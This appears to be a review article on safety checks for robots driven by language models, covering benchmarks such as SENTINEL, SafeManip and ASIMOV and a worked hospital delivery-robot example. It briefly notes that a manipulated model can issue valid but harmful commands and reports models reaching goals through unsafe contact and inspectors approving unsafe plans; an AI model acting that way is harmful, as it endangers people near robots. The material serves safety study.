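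A robot policy had the highest robustness score. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model, saw its score for following instructions fall from 96 to 18 when the researchers added noise to its camera images, blocked part of the lens and dropped frames. These results don't support a simple rule that general models cope with unfamiliar conditions and specialised ones don't.

Huang and colleagues also varied the strictness of the interface, using GPT-6 Astra on ten instruction-following tasks. Astra completed nine tasks with a strict version, which rejected any target position the arm couldn't reach accurately, and all ten with a looser version, which carried out an approximate movement instead. With one attempt per task, that difference could easily be chance. The effect on the number of decisions was clearer, with Astra averaging 47 per task under the looser check and 17 under the strict one. Even with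 the strict check, a task took 32 minutes on average.

*RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern on a later set of harder tasks, which were used to test eight general models and three policies fine-tuned on 200 demonstrations per task. In precision work, such as plugging in a cable, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 33.0 and the best policy scored 4.6. With multi-fingered hands, the policy π0.5 scored 16.8, while no general model scored above 5.2. Yin and colleagues caution that this is not a controlled comparison, because the two groups differed in training, task coverage and the way resources were counted.

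### A general model supervising a specialised one

A robot can use a general-purpose model and a specialised one together. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compared several arrangements on RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 15.6% of the tasks when it controlled the robot directly, and a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for RoboDojo completed 6.9%. When Astra set subgoals and π0.5 carried them out without review, the success rate was 5.8%. When Astra could accept, change or reject π0.5's proposed movements before the robot made them, the success rate was 25.8%.

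Demonstrations helped even more. Astra used them beforehand to write notes and reusable code for each task, which specialised it without changing its weights. With this preparation and the ability to review π0.5's movements, it completed 54.2% of the tasks, but used about seven times as many tokens as the best setup without demonstrations. The preparation helped less when the test tasks differed from the demonstrations, so specialising a model through its notes has some of the same limits as specialising it through training.

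The interface also affected Astra's direct control of the robot, which succeeded in 18.1% of tasks when Astra gave a direction and distance for the gripper, but in only 9.7% when it had to set joint angles. A general model may therefore perform better when the interface leaves the details of movement to conventional software.

Other researchers found a similar division of strengths. *VICTR* (2026) describes Astra as a capable planner but says robot-specific policies are better at physical execution. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at the robotics company Galbot found that help from π0.5 cut Astra's token use across 50 RoboDojo cases from 1.13 billion to 625 million.

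Supervision of this kind relies on another fallible model, so it adds no proof. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also reports trials of Astra on eight physical robots, which show why the controller's own limits remain necessary. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. When contact exceeded a controller's limits, for instance because the gripper touched the table while folding cloth, the robot made a protective stop, which usually ended the trial.

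### The missing safety comparison

None of these studies compared the harm caused by a frontier language model and a specialised one under the same interface and safety checks. Huang and colleagues scored task progress but reported no separate measure of safety. Lyu and colleagues measured safety but didn't test any frontier language models. A different benchmark with a similar name, *RoboColosseum* (2026), tests policies on real robots with and without task-specific training. That design could help isolate the effect of specialisation if the testers also recorded unsafe behaviour.

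For the delivery robot, a fair test would give the LLM and the errand model the same commands, including `no_action()`, and the same speed limits and shield. It would also need many cases involving leaking tubes, ambiguous requests or newly opened wards, because on routine trips to pathology the two models might make so few mistakes that the hospital would learn little about which was safer.

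## What happens when a well-formed command is wrong?

A frontier LLM and a small errand model can both send the delivery robot a command that satisfies the schema and every rule but still does harm. The fault may lie in the command, in the information behind it or in the rules. Types, plan rules, motion prediction and the controller can each catch some of these faults under certain conditions:

| What is wrong | Example | Check that could catch it | What the check needs |
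|---|---|---|---|
| The object or place | Blood samples go to the pharmacy | Type or plan rule | A list of places that depends on the load, and a correct record of the load |
| The estimate of the scene | A trolley is 0.6 metres away, but the scanner reports 1.0 | Motion prediction or controller | A second sensor that doesn't make the same error, or a margin larger than the error |
| A value that is in range but wrong here | 1.5 m/s with an open tray of liquid | Plan rule or controller | A speed limit for open liquids, and a way to tell that the tray is open |
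| The timing | The corridor was clear a second ago | Type with an expiry time, or controller | A short enough expiry time, or a new measurement while there is still room to brake |
| The understanding of the request | "The other lab" means haematology, but the robot goes to pathology | None, unless the mistake breaks a rule | A question to the nurse |
| The request itself | A visitor asks the robot to take bleach to the children's ward | Plan rule | A rule about bleach, and knowledge of what is in the cabinet |
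| A hazard that no rule mentions | A patient's drip line has caught on the cabinet | Controller, if at all | A force limit low enough to stop the robot before the line pulls out |

Most of the conditions in the last column concern facts about the world that the command doesn't contain. The pouring arm at Imperial College London had the same weakness. It collided after a check that worked correctly but relied on incorrect information about the scene.

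The drip line resembles an example in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). A robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm's path is clear of the pitcher, so a collision check passes, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. To prevent this, the robot would have to notice the cord, predict that it would pull the pitcher, and have a rule that covers the result.

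For harmful requests, it also matters who is asking. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot should distinguish a request from permission to change a rule. If a homeowner has barred the robot from a room, a guest's request to fetch something from there should not lift the ban. The command `go(place, speed)` doesn't record who made the request. The hospital could add that information to the command, but it should come from a badge reader or a login, because the LLM might believe a visitor who claims to be a nurse. A manipulated model can also issue valid commands that do harm.

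### A trolley that is closer than it seems

Suppose the LLM outputs `go(pathology_lab, 2.4)` while the robot is in an ordinary corridor. The command is well-formed and breaks no rule. A trolley stands ahead, and the robot's laser scanner measures 1.0 metre of clearance. With braking at 2 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the robot can stop within that distance only from 1.81 m/s or slower, so the controller limits it to that speed.

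But the scanner is near the floor and measures the distance to the trolley's wheels. The trolley's tray sticks out 0.4 metres towards the robot, so the true clearance is 0.6 metres. The robot travels 0.18 metres before the brakes take effect, which leaves 0.42 metres for braking. It hits the tray at

$$\sqrt{1.81^2 - 2 \times 2 \times 0.42} \approx 1.26 \text{ m/s}$$

Every check passed. The type and the rules covered only the command, while the motion prediction and the controller both relied on the scanner's distance, which was wrong. The braking calculation was correct for that distance. Given the true distance, the controller would have limited the robot to 1.36 m/s, and the robot would have stopped in time.

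There is a simple formula for the effect of such an error. The robot was braking to stop at the reported position of the trolley, 0.4 metres beyond the tray. If the scanner overestimates the clearance by $\varepsilon$ and the robot is travelling at the highest speed that the controller allows, it reaches the obstacle at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2a\varepsilon}$$

provided it has started to brake by then. Reducing the error from 40 to 10 centimetres only halves the speed of impact, to 0.63 m/s.

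The hospital could subtract a margin of 0.4 metres from every reading. The robot would then stop short of this tray, but it would also stop short of lift doors and might not enter narrow passages. A second sensor could help without causing these problems if the controller used the lower of the two readings. If each sensor made such an error once in 1,000 readings, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million. But two scanners at the same height would both miss the tray every time. The second sensor would need a different view, such as that of a depth camera near the top of the cabinet.

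### Valid actions and unsafe movements

SENTINEL, the test by Zhan and colleagues that compared plans with simulated movements, helps locate where safety fails. It has three levels. At the first, the model translates safety rules into temporal logic, as described earlier. At the second, the model writes a plan, and a program checks it against the correct formulas. At the third, the model turns each step of a plan into actions, and a simulator carries them out with conventional motion software.

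Some rules can't be checked until the third level. A plan shows whether a robot turns the oven off after using it. But a plan doesn't give distances, so it can't show whether kitchen paper is kept away from the oven while the oven is on.

A model may choose different actions each time it attempts a task, so Zhan and colleagues ran five trials per task and merged them into a tree. Each branch represents a different course of events, and a program searches them all for violations. The first round of tests, in 2025, used mostly older models than the results given earlier. The table shows the figures when the prompt included the safety rules as temporal-logic formulas:

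| Model | Safe plans | Actions that ran without error | Safe movements | Safe movements that also achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.9% | 87.9% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 92.5% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 88.4% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.5% | 92.3% | 15.4% | 3.5% |

An action sequence that runs without a simulator error is the nearest equivalent here to a series of well-formed commands. About nine in ten sequences ran without an error, but at most 15.4% of the resulting movements were safe.

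The plans and movements again came from different tasks, and the researchers chose the movement tasks for their physical hazards, such as liquids near electronics. The motion software also contributed to the failures. It had no safety checks during a movement, and some models gave it raw coordinates that led it along unsafe paths. A real robot with the protective functions described earlier would have prevented some of these violations, though probably not the wet phone.

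Giving the models the rules as formulas improved their plans more consistently than their movements. Claude Sonnet 4's share of safe plans rose from 82.2% to 91.2%, but its share of safe movements went from 5.9% to 5.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved on both, from 83.4% to 96.5% for plans and from 6.8% to 15.4% for movements.

### Safety that depends on earlier events

Many robot safety tests check each moment separately. *MANIGUARD* (2026) says this is true of recent safety tests based on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, and that it limits their ability to detect events in the wrong order. A gripper holding a clean bowl looks safe at any one moment, even if the gripper has just touched raw meat.

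Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, tested for such errors in the movements of vision-language-action policies and similar models. They wrote ten rule templates in eight categories, including collisions, unstable grasps, contamination, and reaching into a cupboard before it is fully open. For example, the rule for a stable grasp is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\bigl(\text{grasped} \rightarrow (\text{stable}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{released})\bigr)$$

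An automaton for each rule runs alongside the simulation. The researchers added a recovery condition that resets the automaton after a violation, so it can count repeated violations and measure how long each lasts.

A policy that does very little could score well on a simple count of violations, so Huang and colleagues divided the number of violations by the number of triggers. A trigger is a time when a rule starts to apply, such as when the robot picks something up. They tested seven policies on 50 kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa365 simulator and 40 tasks from LIBERO. Each policy made 50 attempts at each task it was given.

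In LIBERO, the more successful policies were also safer, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations per trigger. In the more complex kitchens, the correlation was +0.66, so the more successful policies tended to break more rules. Huang and colleagues conclude that a more capable policy isn't necessarily safer. But only five policies took the kitchen tests, and a correlation of that size among five could easily be due to chance. The kitchen results give no reason to assume that a more successful policy is safer there, but they don't establish that it is more dangerous.

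In the kitchen tasks, the rate of violations rose from about 0.03 per trigger in the shortest tasks to about 0.075 in the longest. For a task with ten independent triggers, these rates give a 26% and a 54% chance of at least one violation. Long tasks also tend to have more triggers, which would widen the difference.

Failed attempts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per trigger as successful ones, but successful attempts were not always safe. In tasks such as plating or serving food, successful attempts had a higher violation rate (about 0.10) than all attempts together (about 0.06). The policies often reached the goal in these tasks through unsafe contact, and a test that recorded only success would have counted those attempts as passes.

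The automata read exact positions and contacts from the simulator. On a real robot, they would have to rely on cameras and force sensors, and could miss a violation for the same reason the delivery robot misjudged the trolley.

### Testing a model's sense of danger

SafeManip and SENTINEL check behaviour against written formulas. ASIMOV, a series of benchmarks from Google DeepMind, tests whether models recognise everyday dangers, such as handing a hot cup of coffee to a child.

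Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built the second version, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, from injury reports by emergency departments in about 100 American hospitals. They used generative models to turn the reports into test questions. One part describes a situation in text and asks how severe an injury would be. Another pairs an image with a particular robot's limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". A third uses generated videos of developing dangers.

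A type alone can't enforce the 20-kilogram limit, because a command such as `lift(box_3)` is well-formed whatever the box weighs. Unless the software already has the weight, the model must estimate it from the image. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, no model tested on ASIMOV-2.0 reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body. Models also understood danger better from text than from video, and small models that can run on board a robot did worse than large ones.

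The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced it as a test of models that supervise a robot by calling tools. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities that it measures:

- refusing tasks that violate the robot's operating limits
- triggering an intervention such as a protective stop after a hardware fault or when a person comes too close
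- keeping a vision-language-action policy away from tasks that are infeasible or unlike its training
- asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

Together these abilities address several rows of the first table, but not the timing of commands. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, notes that ASIMOV-Agentic leaves out timed faults and disturbances that occur while the robot is working. A separate benchmark, RT-Safe, keeps the simulated world moving while the model computes its answer, which can reveal a command that was right when the model started but wrong by the time it finished. No benchmark in the survey measures the whole delay, from event to response, on a real robot.

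*ARC* adds that a good score on ASIMOV-Agentic measures how a model behaves under test conditions, but doesn't determine what a particular robot should be allowed to do at a particular site. The benchmark might show that a model usually refuses to lift heavy boxes, but a hospital would still need to decide whether its robot may enter an operating theatre.

### Adding rules for each situation

The hospital could write a rule for each new hazard, for example that nothing may touch a drip line. But many rules in a long list don't apply to the present scene, so software has to select those that do. Tsai and colleagues describe a filter that did this for a robot arm, limiting its movement differently when it carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge.

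*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests rule selection on a larger scale. The system has 93 safety rules in plain language. A small neural network selects the rules that apply to a given task and scene, and GPT-5.5 writes a plan that should follow them. A vision-language model then inspects the plan and either approves it or returns a corrected set of rules, which GPT-5.5 uses to try again. After three failed inspections, the robot calls for human help.

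On 150 unfamiliar combinations of task and scene, the network selected only 37.5% of the rules that applied, and 40.2% of the rules it selected were relevant. It chose exactly the right set in four cases. Choosing the same number of rules by similarity of wording found 24.3% of the applicable rules and never produced exactly the right set. A missed rule can leave a hazard unaddressed, and an irrelevant one can make the robot do unnecessary work.

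The inspector was much more reliable. Depending on the model, it correctly approved or rejected 90.0% to 97.7% of 390 samples. These figures do not separate rejections of safe plans, which waste time, from approvals of unsafe plans, which may hurt somebody.

Repeated attempts also weaken the inspection. Suppose the planner keeps producing unsafe plans, and the inspector wrongly approves each with probability $p$. The chance that at least one of three gets through is

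$$1-(1-p)^3$$

If the errors are independent, this is 6.7% when $p$ is 2.3% and 27% when $p$ is 10%. A planner that learns from the inspector's corrections should do better. A planner that makes the same subtle mistake each time will probably get the same response from the inspector.

Wu and colleagues also let the system learn as it worked through 50 scenes. When the inspector suggested a new rule and GPT-5.5 approved the correction, the system added the rule to its list. Human reviewers judged 16 of the 50 final plans both safe and complete. In successive groups of ten scenes, the counts were three, four, two, two and five. These numbers are too small to establish that the system improved, and Wu and colleagues note that some groups were harder. A bad rule could also get past GPT-5.5 and affect later plans.

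Rules can cover more situations if they refer to properties instead of individual objects. SafeManip does this with a database of 262 kinds of object and fixture and 60 properties, such as "fragile". Any object with a given property inherits the corresponding rules. A hospital could attach a rule to every flexible line connected to a patient, which would cover oxygen tubes as well as drips, provided the robot recognises them.

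Software can also write the rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), the paper that introduced ASIMOV, generated sets of rules from examples of undesirable situations. It then amended them automatically, using difficult cases to make them more general.

Adding checks doesn't help catch a hazard if they all rely on a safety policy that omits it. *LEASH* (2026) tested six models on RoboRisk, a benchmark for robots controlled by foundation models, and found harm rates between 9.06% and 76.92%. It proposes a safety layer with three gates, but they share one safety policy with the planner. If that policy doesn't mention drip lines, all three gates could let the robot pull one out.

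Results from CORE, a system that infers rules for a walking robot from camera images, suggest that enforcing a boundary is easier than choosing the right one. Tsai and colleagues report that CORE's remaining failures in 30 physical trials came from misunderstanding the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

Robots also need a way to detect when a rule stops applying. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that wipes up paint and is interrupted while rinsing the cloth. If it records the cloth as clean because it started the rinse, it may later use the cloth on a light-coloured chair. They propose keeping a restriction until there is evidence that the physical condition has changed. For the hospital's disinfection rule, a sensor in the bay could confirm that the sprayer worked, so that a visit to a bay with an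 empty sprayer wouldn't count as disinfection.

### Asking a person

By asking a question, the robot can resolve errors that no other check in the first table can detect. If a nurse asks it to go to "the other lab", it can reply, "Do you mean haematology?" Asking takes a few seconds, while a wrong delivery could delay a diagnosis.

Asking a clarifying question works only if the robot realises that the request is unclear. SafeGate asked for more information on only 28.3% of ambiguous tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites the PRISM benchmark, in which working out what users left unsaid was "a significant bottleneck for all model families". According to the survey, no known benchmark measures, on real robots with real users, how often a robot does what people want across several sessions. The benefit of clarifying questions in a hospital is therefore largely unmeasured.

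Such a study would also have to count unnecessary questions. Suppose the LLM misinterprets two requests in every 100. If the robot confirmed every request, nurses would answer 98 unnecessary questions to correct two mistakes, and might start to say yes without listening. If the robot asked only when the LLM reported low confidence, it would interrupt nurses less often but still go to the wrong place whenever the LLM reported high confidence in the wrong destination.

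The nurse can correct only what the robot shows or tells her. If she reads `go(pharmacy, 1.5)` on a screen, she can see that the destination is wrong. She can't tell from `go(pathology_lab, 2.4)` that the scanner will misjudge the distance to a trolley. She also can't approve the thousands of corrections the controller makes during a trip. Human confirmation therefore works much better for destinations, loads and unusual requests than for movements.

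Another option is to let the robot act and call a person if something seems to have gone wrong. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 failure detectors based on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 when judging whether a manipulation task had succeeded. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of failures and successes that a detector classifies correctly.

If a detector flagged 77% of failed deliveries and correctly passed 77% of successful ones, and 20 of every 1,000 deliveries failed, it would catch about 15 failures and miss five. It would also raise about 225 false alarms, so staff would find a real failure in only about one alarm out of 16. A barcode scan at the destination would probably be more reliable than a model's judgement of a camera image.

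The definition of failure can also be wrong. Li and colleagues describe an analysis of failed robot tasks in which about a quarter of the failures involved a success condition that the instruction omitted or contradicted. In some of these cases, the robot may have done what it was told. Asking a question beforehand would have helped only if it was about the missing condition.

### Stopping when in doubt

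When nobody is available to answer a question, the robot can stop. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume only when the area was clear. The model supervises the robot through tool calls, so a stop is one of the typed commands it can issue.

Google DeepMind doesn't present this feature as a substitute for certified safety functions. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A hospital would therefore need a separate protective stop even if the model usually detected people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) similarly describes several layers of protection, including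 low-level collision-avoidance systems.

Timing is another reason for a separate stop. Hansen and Xu tested how precisely the model could find a key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3% and its average error was 0.96 seconds. At a flow of 50 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would add about 48 millilitres. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s that began braking that late would travel another 1.4 metres.

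Stopping can also cause harm if the software doesn't account for the load. Tsai and colleagues describe an experiment with a robot arm carrying a container of water. When the software ignored the motion of the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the software modelled the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop, and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees and didn't spill.

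A gentler stop has to start earlier or from a lower speed. If the delivery robot also needed 19% longer to stop with an open container, its deceleration would fall from 2 m/s² to about 1.68 m/s². With one metre of clearance, its highest safe speed would then be 1.67 m/s instead of 1.81 m/s.

Tsai and colleagues count an unfinished task as safe if it ends in a stable state without harm, but stopping alone may not achieve this. A robot that halts while holding a hot drink still has to put it down. The delivery robot can wait with its cabinet closed, provided it isn't blocking an exit. If a drip line has caught on the cabinet, though, the robot shouldn't move again until someone has freed the line. Stopping also leaves the blood samples undelivered, so the robot has to alert someone that they are still on board.
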